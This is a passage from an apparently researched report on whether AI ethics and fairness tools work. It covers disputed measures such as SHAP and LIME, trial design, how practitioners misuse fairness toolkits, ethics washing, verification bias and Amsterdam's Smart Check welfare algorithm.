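Some makers of the other 144 tools relied on expert authors, consulted the people concerned, or gave users a way to send feedback. These are good ways to improve a tool, but an expert can't tell from reading a checklist whether teams using it will find 20% or 80% of their problems.

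### Catalogues and governments as gatekeepers

Few buyers can test a tool thoroughly, so many will rely on a catalogue or a government's advice. To see which tools these sources accept, Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 tools and related projects for *Risky Analysis*. Eighteen fully met their definition of an AI governance tool, and seven of those (38.9%) mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three disputed measures: SHAP, LIME, and fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule.

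| Tool | How the disputed measures appear |
|---|---|
| Chile's standard bidding terms for AI projects | Mention LIME as a possible explanation method |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Covers SHAP in a detailed workbook section |
| India's responsible AI principles | Mention SHAP and LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's fairness methodology | Refers to the four-fifths rule and names AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas |
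| Singapore's AI Verify | Includes SHAP in its software |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | Gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider |
| OECD catalogue | Lists tools that use the measures |

As the table shows, the 38.9% needs careful interpretation because a passing mention counts as much as working software. AI Fairness 360 contains many metrics, so naming it is not the same as recommending the four-fifths rule. A related document from the Monetary Authority of Singapore warned that explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME may introduce bias. According to IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Kaye acknowledged that the researchers didn't know enough about the Authority's tool to say how much the four-fifths rule affected it.

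In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye put the finding more strongly, saying that 38% of the tools included "faulty AI fixes". The count doesn't support this, because it shows only how many tools refer to disputed measures, not how many give wrong results because of them.

The number of disputed entries in the OECD catalogue is also uncertain. Kaye and Dixon report at least 12 in their main findings but list 15 in an appendix. One of the 15 is Data Shapley, which uses Shapley values to estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's performance, so objections to explaining predictions with SHAP don't automatically apply to it.

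Their broader concern is still reasonable. IBM's engineers put a measure based on the four-fifths rule into AI Fairness 360, Singapore's government included that package in AI Verify, and companies elsewhere can download AI Verify. At each step, people may assume someone earlier checked whether the measure suits its new purpose.

Kaye and Dixon describe the OECD's vetting as a check by OECD staff and partner organisations that submissions are accurate and objective. But an entry for SHAP could describe the method accurately and still leave readers unaware of its problems.

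Kaye told Hendrix in January 2024 that the OECD had acknowledged the criticisms and talked about better documentation. That may be the most realistic improvement, because testing every tool in the large catalogue would be very expensive. Kaye and Dixon propose that each entry cover the tool's intended context, cost, funding, maintenance, and evidence of validity and reliability. Buyers could then see when an entry lists no evidence.

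Governments have more power than a catalogue because they can set conditions for what they buy. Under Chile's procurement guidance, public agencies should determine suitable fairness metrics themselves instead of leaving this to the vendor, and should evaluate the metrics as well as the system. This makes it harder for a vendor to pick whichever measure makes its product look best. But Chile's bidding terms also mention LIME, so such conditions can also spread a doubtful method.

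Gatekeepers would evaluate tools better if they had somewhere to test them. In comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, the World Privacy Forum asked for support for a "verifiable, repeatable" environment for testing AI governance tools. Many buyers could then use one laboratory's results instead of each repeating the tests or going without them.

### Faults that appear only in use

In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) concludes that tools need adequate assessment before release, but that some shortcomings may stay hidden until people use them. The study compares how people put tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore into practice, looking at how they interpret a tool's measures, how organisations implement it, and what its users want.

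Users' motives are especially hard to test before a tool is adopted. A department that scores low on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has fewer obligations, while a volunteer who fills it in for a laboratory study gains nothing from a low score. Such a study might well reveal a confusing question, such as the one that led a department to score a benefit as a risk, but it would probably not reveal the temptation to claim just enough mitigation points to lower the score.

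Evaluation before adoption can also miss conflicts between priorities. According to the World Privacy Forum, Chile's social security and medical insurance agency had trouble balancing the new responsible AI criteria against vendors' costs. This conflict might never arise in a laboratory exercise without a budget.

Canadian officials had already revised their assessment tool before the 2025 update. The World Privacy Forum, which interviewed officials and users of the tool, reports that the tool's designers changed its criteria, its requirements and how it scores risk.

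Learning from use is risky, because organisations apply a faulty tool to real systems until somebody notices the fault. A sensible order would be a laboratory test, a pilot with a few organisations, and then wider use with published results.

### What a proper trial would look like

None of the methods in the first table, as the publications typically used them, can show how teams would have done without the tool. A randomised trial can. For a checklist meant to help teams that build hiring software, it might go like this:

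1. Researchers build a hiring system with known problems. For example, it might mark down gaps in employment, which hurts people who took time off for illness.
2. They recruit product teams and assign them at random to work with or without the checklist. With enough teams, this makes the two groups similar even in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they care about ethics.
3. Every team gets the same system and the same time to prepare it for release. Teams without the checklist hold an open discussion of ethics, because otherwise any benefit might come from the extra hours of talking.
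4. Researchers who don't know which teams had the checklist count the problems each team found. They then test the final systems to see which problems the teams fixed.

To measure false alarms, the researchers should give some teams a system without planted problems. They should also plant a problem that the checklist doesn't mention. If teams with the checklist find that problem less often than teams without the checklist, the checklist is probably drawing their attention away from it. Wong and colleagues worried about this effect but didn't test for it.

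Suppose 30% of teams find a problem without the checklist and 50% find it with the checklist. The number of teams needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.3 and 0.5, and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5% if the checklist does nothing. The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the difference at 80% if it is real. The trial needs about 93 teams per group, or 186 in total.

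The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Rate without the checklist | Rate with the checklist | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |
| 15% | 25% | 250 |

The last row is for a trial in which the researchers count problems fixed instead of problems found, and only half of the teams that find the problem also fix it. Problems fixed is the more useful outcome, but measuring it requires a much larger trial.

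Small trials can easily mislead. Suppose a researcher gives a checklist to ten teams and not to ten others, and the problem is found by five teams with the checklist and three without it. If the checklist had no effect and eight of the 20 teams were going to find the problem anyway, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still appear about 65% of the time.

Colleagues may also share the checklist with teams that aren't supposed to have it. Researchers can prevent this by assigning whole companies to one group or the other, but teams from the same company tend to resemble each other, so each extra team adds less information. With five teams per company and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, each group would need about 130 teams from 26 companies.

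If each of the 186 teams has four people and works for two days, the trial takes about 1,500 working days. That is too much for most toolmakers, but a government that plans to make thousands of organisations use a checklist will require far more work from them.

Smaller experiments already exist, such as Boyd's 2021 study, *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, which Berman and colleagues cite. Boyd asked 23 people to work on a machine learning problem using a dataset with deliberate ethical faults, and gave 11 of them a datasheet describing the dataset. Those with a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. The comparison group makes this better evidence than a satisfaction survey. But the participants worked alone on one dataset, and people who mention a problem may not fix it.

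Another publication in Berman and colleagues' sample compared an automated tool with an interactive one and found that automation made people more efficient but might reduce their understanding. This comparison can help someone choose between the two tools, but it doesn't show whether either is better than using no tool. Controlled experiments seem rare in the wider field too, since only two of the 161 studies in a 2026 review ran one. The planted-fault tests of AI auditors resemble controlled experiments, but they can't show how a human team would behave because software does the auditing.

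### Whether tools change too fast for trials

Developers update many AI ethics tools continually, and the teams that use them keep changing their own practices. Experimenters usually assume that what they are testing stays the same. As Berman and colleagues acknowledge, these changes make trials difficult, and a two-year trial could end up evaluating a version that nobody uses any more.

This is a good objection to running a large trial for every version of every tool, but a much weaker reason to run none. The trial described above takes each team only two days, so once the teams are available, researchers could finish before the next major version. The idea behind a tool also tends to last longer than its code. The four-fifths rule, for example, dates from 1978. Similarly, researchers can test whether a written list of harms helps teams notice them without worrying much about whether they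 have the latest wording.

The objection would also rule out last year's workshops and case studies, because the tool has changed since those too. A toolmaker who dismisses trials for this reason can't consistently advertise an old usability study.

Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers test new teaching methods even though schools change too, as governments alter policies, pupils move between classes during a study, and teachers go on strike. They treat education and medicine as imperfect models, since both fields have produced results that other researchers couldn't reproduce. Both fields also have a long history of public oversight, which AI development mostly lacks.

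When random assignment is impossible, these fields use other comparisons, such as difference-in-differences. Suppose a company gives a toolkit to half its offices, and the average number of ethical problems fixed per office rises from 10 to 16 a year. In the other offices it rises from 10 to 13. The toolkit's estimated effect is three extra fixes per office a year, because three of the six would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that both sets of offices would have changed by the same amount without the toolkit, which may be false if the most eager managers got it first.

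Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Canada's assessment has a suitable cut-off at 25%, where compulsory peer review begins. Projects that score 24% and 26% should be very similar, so if those just above the line later cause fewer problems, the extra safeguards probably helped. There may be too few published assessments to use this method yet. It would also fail if departments adjusted their answers to stay under the line, because the projects on either side would then differ in how honestly departments had answered.

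Education also has a model for sharing results. The US Department of Education's research institute runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews studies of teaching methods against common standards and publishes its conclusions. A similar service for AI ethics tools could help a small recruitment firm decide which results to trust. It would need more than one measure of success. Critics of education research warn that a single learning outcome may end up measuring how well students take tests, and toolmakers could similarly design their tools to find the problems that testers usually plant. Testers could reduce this risk by keeping the problems secret and changing them often.

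If no such comparison is possible, an evaluation can at least check the steps between using a tool and getting the desired result. According to Berman and colleagues, a dataset template works only if the people who write the documentation record the relevant facts and other developers read it before they choose a dataset. Researchers can check both conditions in an ordinary company without running a trial. If hardly anyone reads the documents, the template can't be preventing much misuse.

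### Questions to ask before adopting a tool

A buyer will rarely find a large trial of a tool, but can still learn a lot by asking its maker specific questions. Several of these follow from the documentation that Kaye and Dixon recommend. A regulator should ask the same questions and expect stronger answers before making a tool compulsory.

- What is supposed to change when people use the tool, and what evidence is there for each step? "Greater awareness" is a poor answer unless the maker can explain what aware people then do differently.
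- Who tested it, who paid for the test, and does the maker sell anything that depends on a good result?
- What did the people in the test do? A week of ordinary work by whole teams is much better evidence than an hour alone with a public dataset.
- How many known problems did users find, how many did similar people find without the tool, and how many false alarms were there?
- Which version did the researchers test, and what has changed since?
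- Where does the tool not apply? A maker who can't name an unsuitable country, type of system or kind of decision probably hasn't looked for one.
- Does any score depend on SHAP, LIME or an 80% threshold, and why does that measure suit this purpose?
- How much staff time does the tool take, including the time to investigate what it flags?
- How can users report faults in the tool, and which reported faults has the maker fixed?
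- Can the tool find a problem that the buyer already knows about? The buyer can plant one in a copy of its own system and give the copy to a team that doesn't know what is wrong with it. A few days of this may reveal more than the maker's brochure, especially if the team finds nothing.

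## What organisations do with a tool's results

A trial with a planted fault can show whether a team can use a tool, but not what a company will do with a finding in ordinary work. Suppose a vendor's engineer runs a fairness toolkit a week before release and finds that the hiring software selects 72% of qualified applicants from one group but only 50% from another. Applicants will benefit only if the engineer reads these numbers correctly, a manager takes them seriously, and the company agrees to pay for a repair.

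The broadest evidence on these steps comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three involved observing and questioning people as they worked, and only two used controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of the problems practitioners report, but much weaker evidence of how often those problems occur.

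### More use, but little time or training

Companies seem to use the tools more than they used to. In studies from before 2022, many participants had never used a fairness toolkit or even heard of one. In studies since 2023, many participants said they use such tools in their daily work, often after adapting them. Some companies now count good documentation towards staff performance targets.

Later studies may have interviewed more people with ethics jobs, which could explain part of this change. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. These practitioners thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But this is evidence about attitudes, and someone can take ethics seriously without having time to test anything.

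More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the necessary expertise, and more than 120 report that companies give this work low priority, so at least 81 papers, about half, report both problems. Training alone therefore probably won't be enough, though counts of papers don't show what share of companies have either problem.

### Whether people understand the results

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists understand explanation tools. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and built six such problems into an exercise using 1994 US income data. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then did the exercise, using either SHAP to examine a model or a simpler kind of model that comes with its own charts.

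| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For some high earners, the average age (38) had replaced the real one | 4 of 11 |
| The data recorded education twice, which made each copy look less important | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
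| One type of employer appeared under several names | 1 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages made predicted income jump at 38. One participant saw the jump and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded "All's good!" The agreement meant little because the test and SHAP used the same altered data.

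Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for release as the people who saw the correct charts did. Across both groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready. One participant used a scrambled chart to plausibly explain why a married, college-educated person would have a high income.

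People may therefore sense that something is wrong and still recommend a release. The participants had nothing at stake, though, and might have been more careful with a real product.

This study had no comparison group without explanation tools, but an experiment with 119 practitioners in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) did. Those who got static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without explanation tools, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem and took more mental effort. The researchers attribute this to people settling for the first answer that seems good enough, which a chart quickly provides.

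Making explanations simpler may not help either. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people were more likely to misinterpret the explanations that were easiest to understand, because they inferred information that the explanations didn't contain. For example, a recruiter who sees that a gap in employment lowered an applicant's score might conclude that people with such gaps do worse work.

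The person who runs a tool often also has to explain the result to someone else. Deng and colleagues (2026) describe many studies in which engineers lacked training in presenting fairness audits or SHAP results to managers and compliance staff. Compliance staff also struggled to turn policies into instructions for engineers. A manager may then decide on the release based on a one-line summary such as "fairness checks complete", which could mean that the engineer found no gap or that they found one and reported it.

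### How people misuse fairness toolkits

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), 11 practitioners built a model to decide which Portuguese secondary school students needed extra tutoring. They had all encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. They then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for about half an hour, chose one, and tried to apply it while thinking aloud.

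Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of these nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other features might stand in for the ones they removed, as the school did for sex in the earlier SHAP example. If they had also deleted sex from the test data, the toolkit could not have compared boys with girls.

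The toolkits also influenced what participants chose to predict. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported this better. This could change who gets help. A model that only sorts students into "pass" and "fail" treats someone who narrowly fails the same as someone who can barely follow the lessons, so a school with ten tutoring places and 30 predicted failures couldn't use it to decide whom to help first.

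Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one considered the implications of the choice of metric or sensitive features. Their limited time may explain some of the copying, but they said they would work the same way in their jobs. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had already used one of two fairness toolkits. As a first task, all 30 worked on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on a toolkit and did a second task. Before the tutorial, they didn't think of fairness on their own. Afterwards, they discussed unfair outputs and how to reduce them, so the toolkits did raise awareness.

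But 12 of the 30 participants ran every available metric without considering what each one meant. They often picked metrics arbitrarily and declared the model satisfactory if those reached certain values. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with two of the 11 most experienced people. Experience probably helps, though with groups this small, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

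Running many metrics makes it easy to find one that the model passes. Suppose an unfair model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten metrics, and the results are independent. It then has an 89% chance of passing at least one. Real metrics overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but still higher than with a single metric. Teams can avoid this problem by writing down which metric matters, and what value is acceptable, before they see any results.

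Deng and colleagues (2026) describe these practitioners as trying to "falsely justify" their models' fairness. Balayn and colleagues describe arbitrary choices, which suggests carelessness more than deceit. The difference matters because better guidance can help someone who doesn't understand the metrics, but it might also help a dishonest person deceive more effectively.

These studies are several years old, and most of their participants would find more help today. According to the 2026 review, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that many fairness specialists in industry had built their own testing procedures. Habiba and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners were adapting SHAP and LIME explanations to their readers. But Cinca and colleagues (2025) still found people who wanted to use fairness toolkits without understanding how the main metrics differ, and Balayn (2025), in *Harmful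 Impacts of ML*, found that developers had no standard way of dealing with harm. The newer evidence suggests that some specialists have improved a lot, while many other developers still make the old mistakes.

### Whether anyone can delay a release

A manager may understand a finding and still refuse to delay a release. Deng and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners often face resistance from leaders when ethics work would cost money or postpone a launch. Practitioners usually have to fit their tests into schedules and budgets set by product teams. Smith and colleagues found that even specialists often had time only for superficial checks.

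A 2019 study by Metcalf and colleagues found that organisations sometimes told staff to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, rather than actively look for harmful bias. Staff with such instructions have little reason to run a test that might reveal a problem nobody outside the organisation has noticed.

Start-ups find it especially hard to support this work because they are under pressure to survive and seldom have dedicated staff for it. At a ten-person recruitment firm, the only engineer who understands the fairness test may also have to finish the product in time for a Friday launch.

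Many companies also had no rule for what to do after a bad result. In the survey by Deng and colleagues (2022), only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it didn't, and 11 weren't sure. More companies probably have such a process now, since later studies describe formal policies, committees and internal audits. But a committee that can only advise can't stop a release. The review describes proposals for algorithm review boards, modelled on the boards that approve medical research, but these boards remain rare and often lack clear authority.

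Deng and colleagues (2026) recommend making specific people responsible, giving staff a way to escalate concerns, and building the checks into launch decisions. The hiring vendor could decide before testing that a gap of more than ten percentage points in true positive rates stops the release unless a named executive approves it in writing. The engineer then wouldn't have to argue about what counts as serious in the week of the deadline. The vendor should also count the approvals, because the rule would achieve little if the executive approved everything.

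### What a one-page tool changed

Simple tools can still do some good. The Data Ethics Canvas, from the British nonprofit Open Data Institute, is a single page with 15 groups of questions about a project's data, the people it affects, its possible harms and ways to reduce them. In *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl report on interviews from early 2025 with 22 people who had used the canvas in companies, public bodies and nonprofits.

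The Canvas mainly helped people start a discussion and reach agreement. It gave engineers, managers and front-line staff a common vocabulary, and its single page was less off-putting than a long guide. It also gave some legitimacy to people who raised concerns. One of them said the team could point to the Canvas when others asked why it was questioning things, to show that "we're not just making this stuff up".

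Two participants said that using the Canvas had stopped a project because it was too risky. Five said that the Canvas had allowed projects to go ahead, because people saw ways to deal with their concerns. Others used the results to inform senior managers or added concerns to a project's list of risks.

These reports don't show whether the decisions were right, since a stopped project might have been harmless and one that went ahead might have hurt people. They also don't show what teams would have done without the Canvas. A team that was already worried might have stopped anyway.

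Follow-up was the weakest part. People who ran workshops often didn't know whether anyone had acted on the results, and nobody had formally evaluated whether using the Canvas led to change. Several thought a workshop of one to three hours was too short to work out what to do next. One participant said the Canvas identifies possible harms but "doesn't link to the enforcement work".

Two participants had created their own versions with compulsory follow-up. One of them had used a Canvas workshop to persuade senior colleagues, and the organisation then introduced strict requirements to act on concerns. This participant was also one of the two who reported that a project had been stopped. It is only one case, but it suggests that the Canvas works better when an organisation already requires someone to respond to the results.

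Worth and colleagues probably heard a favourable account of the Canvas, because most interviewees championed it in their organisations, seven worked for the Open Data Institute, and two of the three researchers work there part-time. The interviewees therefore had little reason to exaggerate their doubts about follow-up, which makes those doubts more convincing.

### Finding the step that failed

If a company's product still hurts people after the company has used an ethics tool, it has to find out whether the tool is invalid, was misused, or gave results that were ignored, because each problem needs a different remedy. The company can test the tool and how people use it by giving it to different people along with a system that has a known fault. It can also check its records of past findings to see whether anyone acted on them.

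| What the company observes | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with plenty of time miss the known fault | The tool is invalid for this purpose | Use a different measure |
| Experts find it, but ordinary staff don't | Staff misuse the tool | Provide training, clearer guidance or more time, or have a specialist run it |
| Staff have reported real faults, but products went out unchanged | Managers ignore the results | Give somebody the authority to delay a release |

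Improving a tool may help much less than getting managers to act on its findings. Suppose a company's tool detects 80% of its unfair systems, staff interpret half of those findings correctly, and managers act on a fifth of the correctly interpreted findings. The company then repairs 8% of its unfair systems. A perfect tool would raise this to only 10%, perfect interpretation would raise it to 16%, and acting on every correctly interpreted finding would raise it to 40%. These figures are invented, and in another company the tool itself might be the main problem.

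The faults can also cause one another. If most new users of a toolkit remove sex from the data, the toolkit's design is partly responsible. Deng and colleagues (2022) suggest adding warnings about common mistakes like this one. Deadlines can cause misuse too, and training won't help people who already know how to use the tool properly but have only an afternoon for the test. False alarms can lead managers to ignore results. If managers investigated 20 warnings last year and found one real problem, giving the person who runs the tool more authority would mostly cause unnecessary delays.

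### Whether the tools are ethics washing

Critics accuse some companies of ethics washing, which means using ethics tools mainly to look responsible without changing what they do. Ignoring a tool's result doesn't prove ethics washing, because the company may have meant to act but run out of time, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

Comparing what a company does after good and bad results would give stronger evidence. If it releases 95% of the products that pass a fairness test and 95% of those that fail, all unchanged, the test isn't affecting its decisions. If it also advertises the test to customers, the charge is fairly convincing. Internal documents could show intent, for example by recording that managers chose to test only products that were sure to pass.

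Deng and colleagues (2026) cite Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024), who describe organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without seriously addressing the harms. Hadley and colleagues (2024) describe companies that followed ethical practices only when these suited their business. Practitioners in other studies feared that their own work was becoming box-ticking. Practitioners are well placed to see what happens inside a company, so ethics washing very probably occurs. But Deng and colleagues' review doesn't estimate how common it is, and fear of box-ticking may reflect a lack of time more than an intent to mislead.

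Research on other laws makes the charge more plausible. Edelman found that American employers responded to laws against discrimination by setting up personnel procedures, which courts treated as evidence of good faith even when the underlying practices hadn't changed. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance and think it may already be emerging in AI ethics work.

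Defenders reply that people inside companies use the tools to gain leverage. An engineer who says "I'm worried about this" is easier to dismiss than one who can show that the software fails a test the company has publicly promised to use. The interviews about the Canvas and the survey by Deng and colleagues (2022) both support this reply. In the survey, 22 of 24 respondents said that stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. Advocates can create some of that demand by showing managers a clear result. They also win support by pointing to new regulations, customer requests, and the risk to the company's reputation.

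Both sides can be right about the same company. Its executives may adopt a tool for publicity, and an employee may then use it to get a harmful feature removed. But an employee who relies on the company's self-interest is likely to fail when fixing a problem would cost more than the bad publicity. The best evidence for the defenders would be cases in which an advocate used a tool to win an expensive change. The two Canvas projects that were stopped come closest, but nobody has reported what they cost.

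Regulators could make symbolic compliance harder by asking what a company did with its results as well as whether it ran the test. Deng and colleagues (2026) recommend requiring companies to justify trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. For the hiring software, the company's record might include the gap of 22 percentage points found in the test, the name of the executive who approved the release anyway, and the reason for the approval. Executives who have to sign such a record may think harder about the decision, and a regulator or court could later judge whether the reason was good enough.

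## Why failures go undetected

When an AI ethics tool misses a fault, it reports no problem, the product is released, and usually nobody checks again. Executives can't be held accountable for a fault that nobody has found, and the organisation can go on trusting a tool that misses half of the faults it is supposed to find.

### How checking only flagged systems hides the misses

Suppose a regulator uses a tool to screen 1,000 AI systems, 400 of which have a serious problem. The tool has a sensitivity of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%:

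| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| Cleared | 200 | 540 | 740 |
| **Total** | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The regulator thoroughly investigates the 260 flagged systems and confirms 200 problems. It does not investigate the 740 cleared systems. The tool flagged every problem the regulator knows about, so its sensitivity seems to be 100%. But another 200 faulty systems, 27% of those cleared, are in use.

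This is verification bias. The regulator couldn't detect it by investigating the flagged systems more carefully, because those 260 investigations would give the same results if only 10 of the cleared systems were faulty, which would make the tool's sensitivity 95%.

The flagged systems do show that 77% of the tool's warnings (200 of 260) were right. A toolmaker could truthfully advertise this figure, but a buyer might easily mistake it for the share of problems the tool finds.

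To learn the true sensitivity, the regulator has to check some of the cleared systems. If it picks a tenth of them at random, it will check 74 and can expect to find about 20 faults. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, set out the calculation for software that searches medical records for patients with a particular condition:

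sensitivity = a / (a + c × N/m)

Here a is the number of real problems among the flagged cases, c is the number found in the sample of cleared cases, N is the number of cleared cases, and m is the sample size. With 20 real problems found in the sample, the estimate is 200 / (200 + 20 × 740/74), or 50%. The 95% confidence interval by their method runs from about 41% to 59%, which is narrow enough to show that the tool isn't perfect.

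### The same error in medicine

The idea comes from research on medical tests. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a scan that checks whether oesophageal cancer has spread. Doctors can confirm a spot that lights up on the scan by taking a biopsy, but if nothing lights up, they don't know where to put the needle, so they can't check whether the scan missed something.

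Sometimes doctors could check the negative results but have little reason to. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors typically recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about the men below it. In one large prevention trial, doctors took biopsies from 2,950 men who had stayed at or below that threshold and found cancer in 449 of them, or 15%. (Most of these cancers were not high-grade, so the number of serious misses was much smaller.)

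Medical researchers often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals. Nobody seems to have done a similar count for AI ethics tools, but the conditions for the bias are common. Even the New York State Comptroller's recheck of the city's work covered only employers that had posted audits.

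### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair algorithm for welfare applications shows what it takes to discover a failure. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the MIT Technology Review article.

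The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can request bank records and visit people's homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to be less biased than its caseworkers and to lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors.

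The city took many precautions with Smart Check, an "explainable boosting machine", which is a type of model whose predictions people can trace more easily than most. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality, age and likely stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. The city also carried out a human rights assessment and consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of which approved.

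The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to stop. The city dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's criticism, but continued with the project.

To test for bias, the city had to choose a definition of fairness. It decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group, to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. According to Lighthouse Reports, experts re-investigated the applications that the model flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm.

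| Who or what selected the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in the test | Men (by 14%), people without Dutch citizenship (by 30%), and people with a non-Western nationality (nearly twice as often) |
| Reweighted model, in the test | Men still, but almost no gap by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

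Reweighting means giving some past cases more influence than others when training the model. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, the city gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications that hadn't deserved investigation. This weakened the pattern that had led the model to associate non-Western applicants with errors.

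The reweighted model passed the city's test for bias by nationality, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. When the city used it for several months in 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications, the bias came back in the opposite direction.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports points out that more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. This difference could explain why the model flagged too many people in the pilot, but not why it started to disadvantage different groups.

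Accounts of the pilot also conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, the final evaluation found fewer false alarms and apparently better performance than the old method, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile than the two accounts of performance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 17% of the women and 14% of the men. This gap is about as large as the reported one, but an unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large by chance, in either direction, about one time in ten. The city may therefore have measured a real gap in the pilot without being able to tell whether it would persist.

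The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The city council later agreed. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their bias.

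### How the failure came to light

If Amsterdam had stopped testing after the reweighting, Smart Check would have looked like a success. The city discovered the failure because it ran a pilot and counted wrongful flags in each group.

Outsiders could check the result because the city released several versions of the model and its documentation. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*). The tests revealed a bias against applicants with children, which the city hadn't looked for. But the journalists had to trust the officials' numbers, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

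The early test also couldn't show how many faulty applications the model cleared, because only flagged applications were re-investigated. This was enough to measure how many people in each group the model wrongly flagged, which was the city's definition of fairness, but it was much weaker evidence that the model was good at finding errors.

The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register contains little of this. Its entry on Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists the status as "Out of use" but still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assesses applications better than staff do. The entry describes the pilot as a plan and gives no results, although it was last edited in September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot ended.

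The statement about bias may accurately summarize the test before the pilot. The city didn't hide the outcome either, since officials discussed it with the city council. But another city considering a similar system could read the register entry and conclude that reweighting had worked.

### When nobody connects the harm to the system

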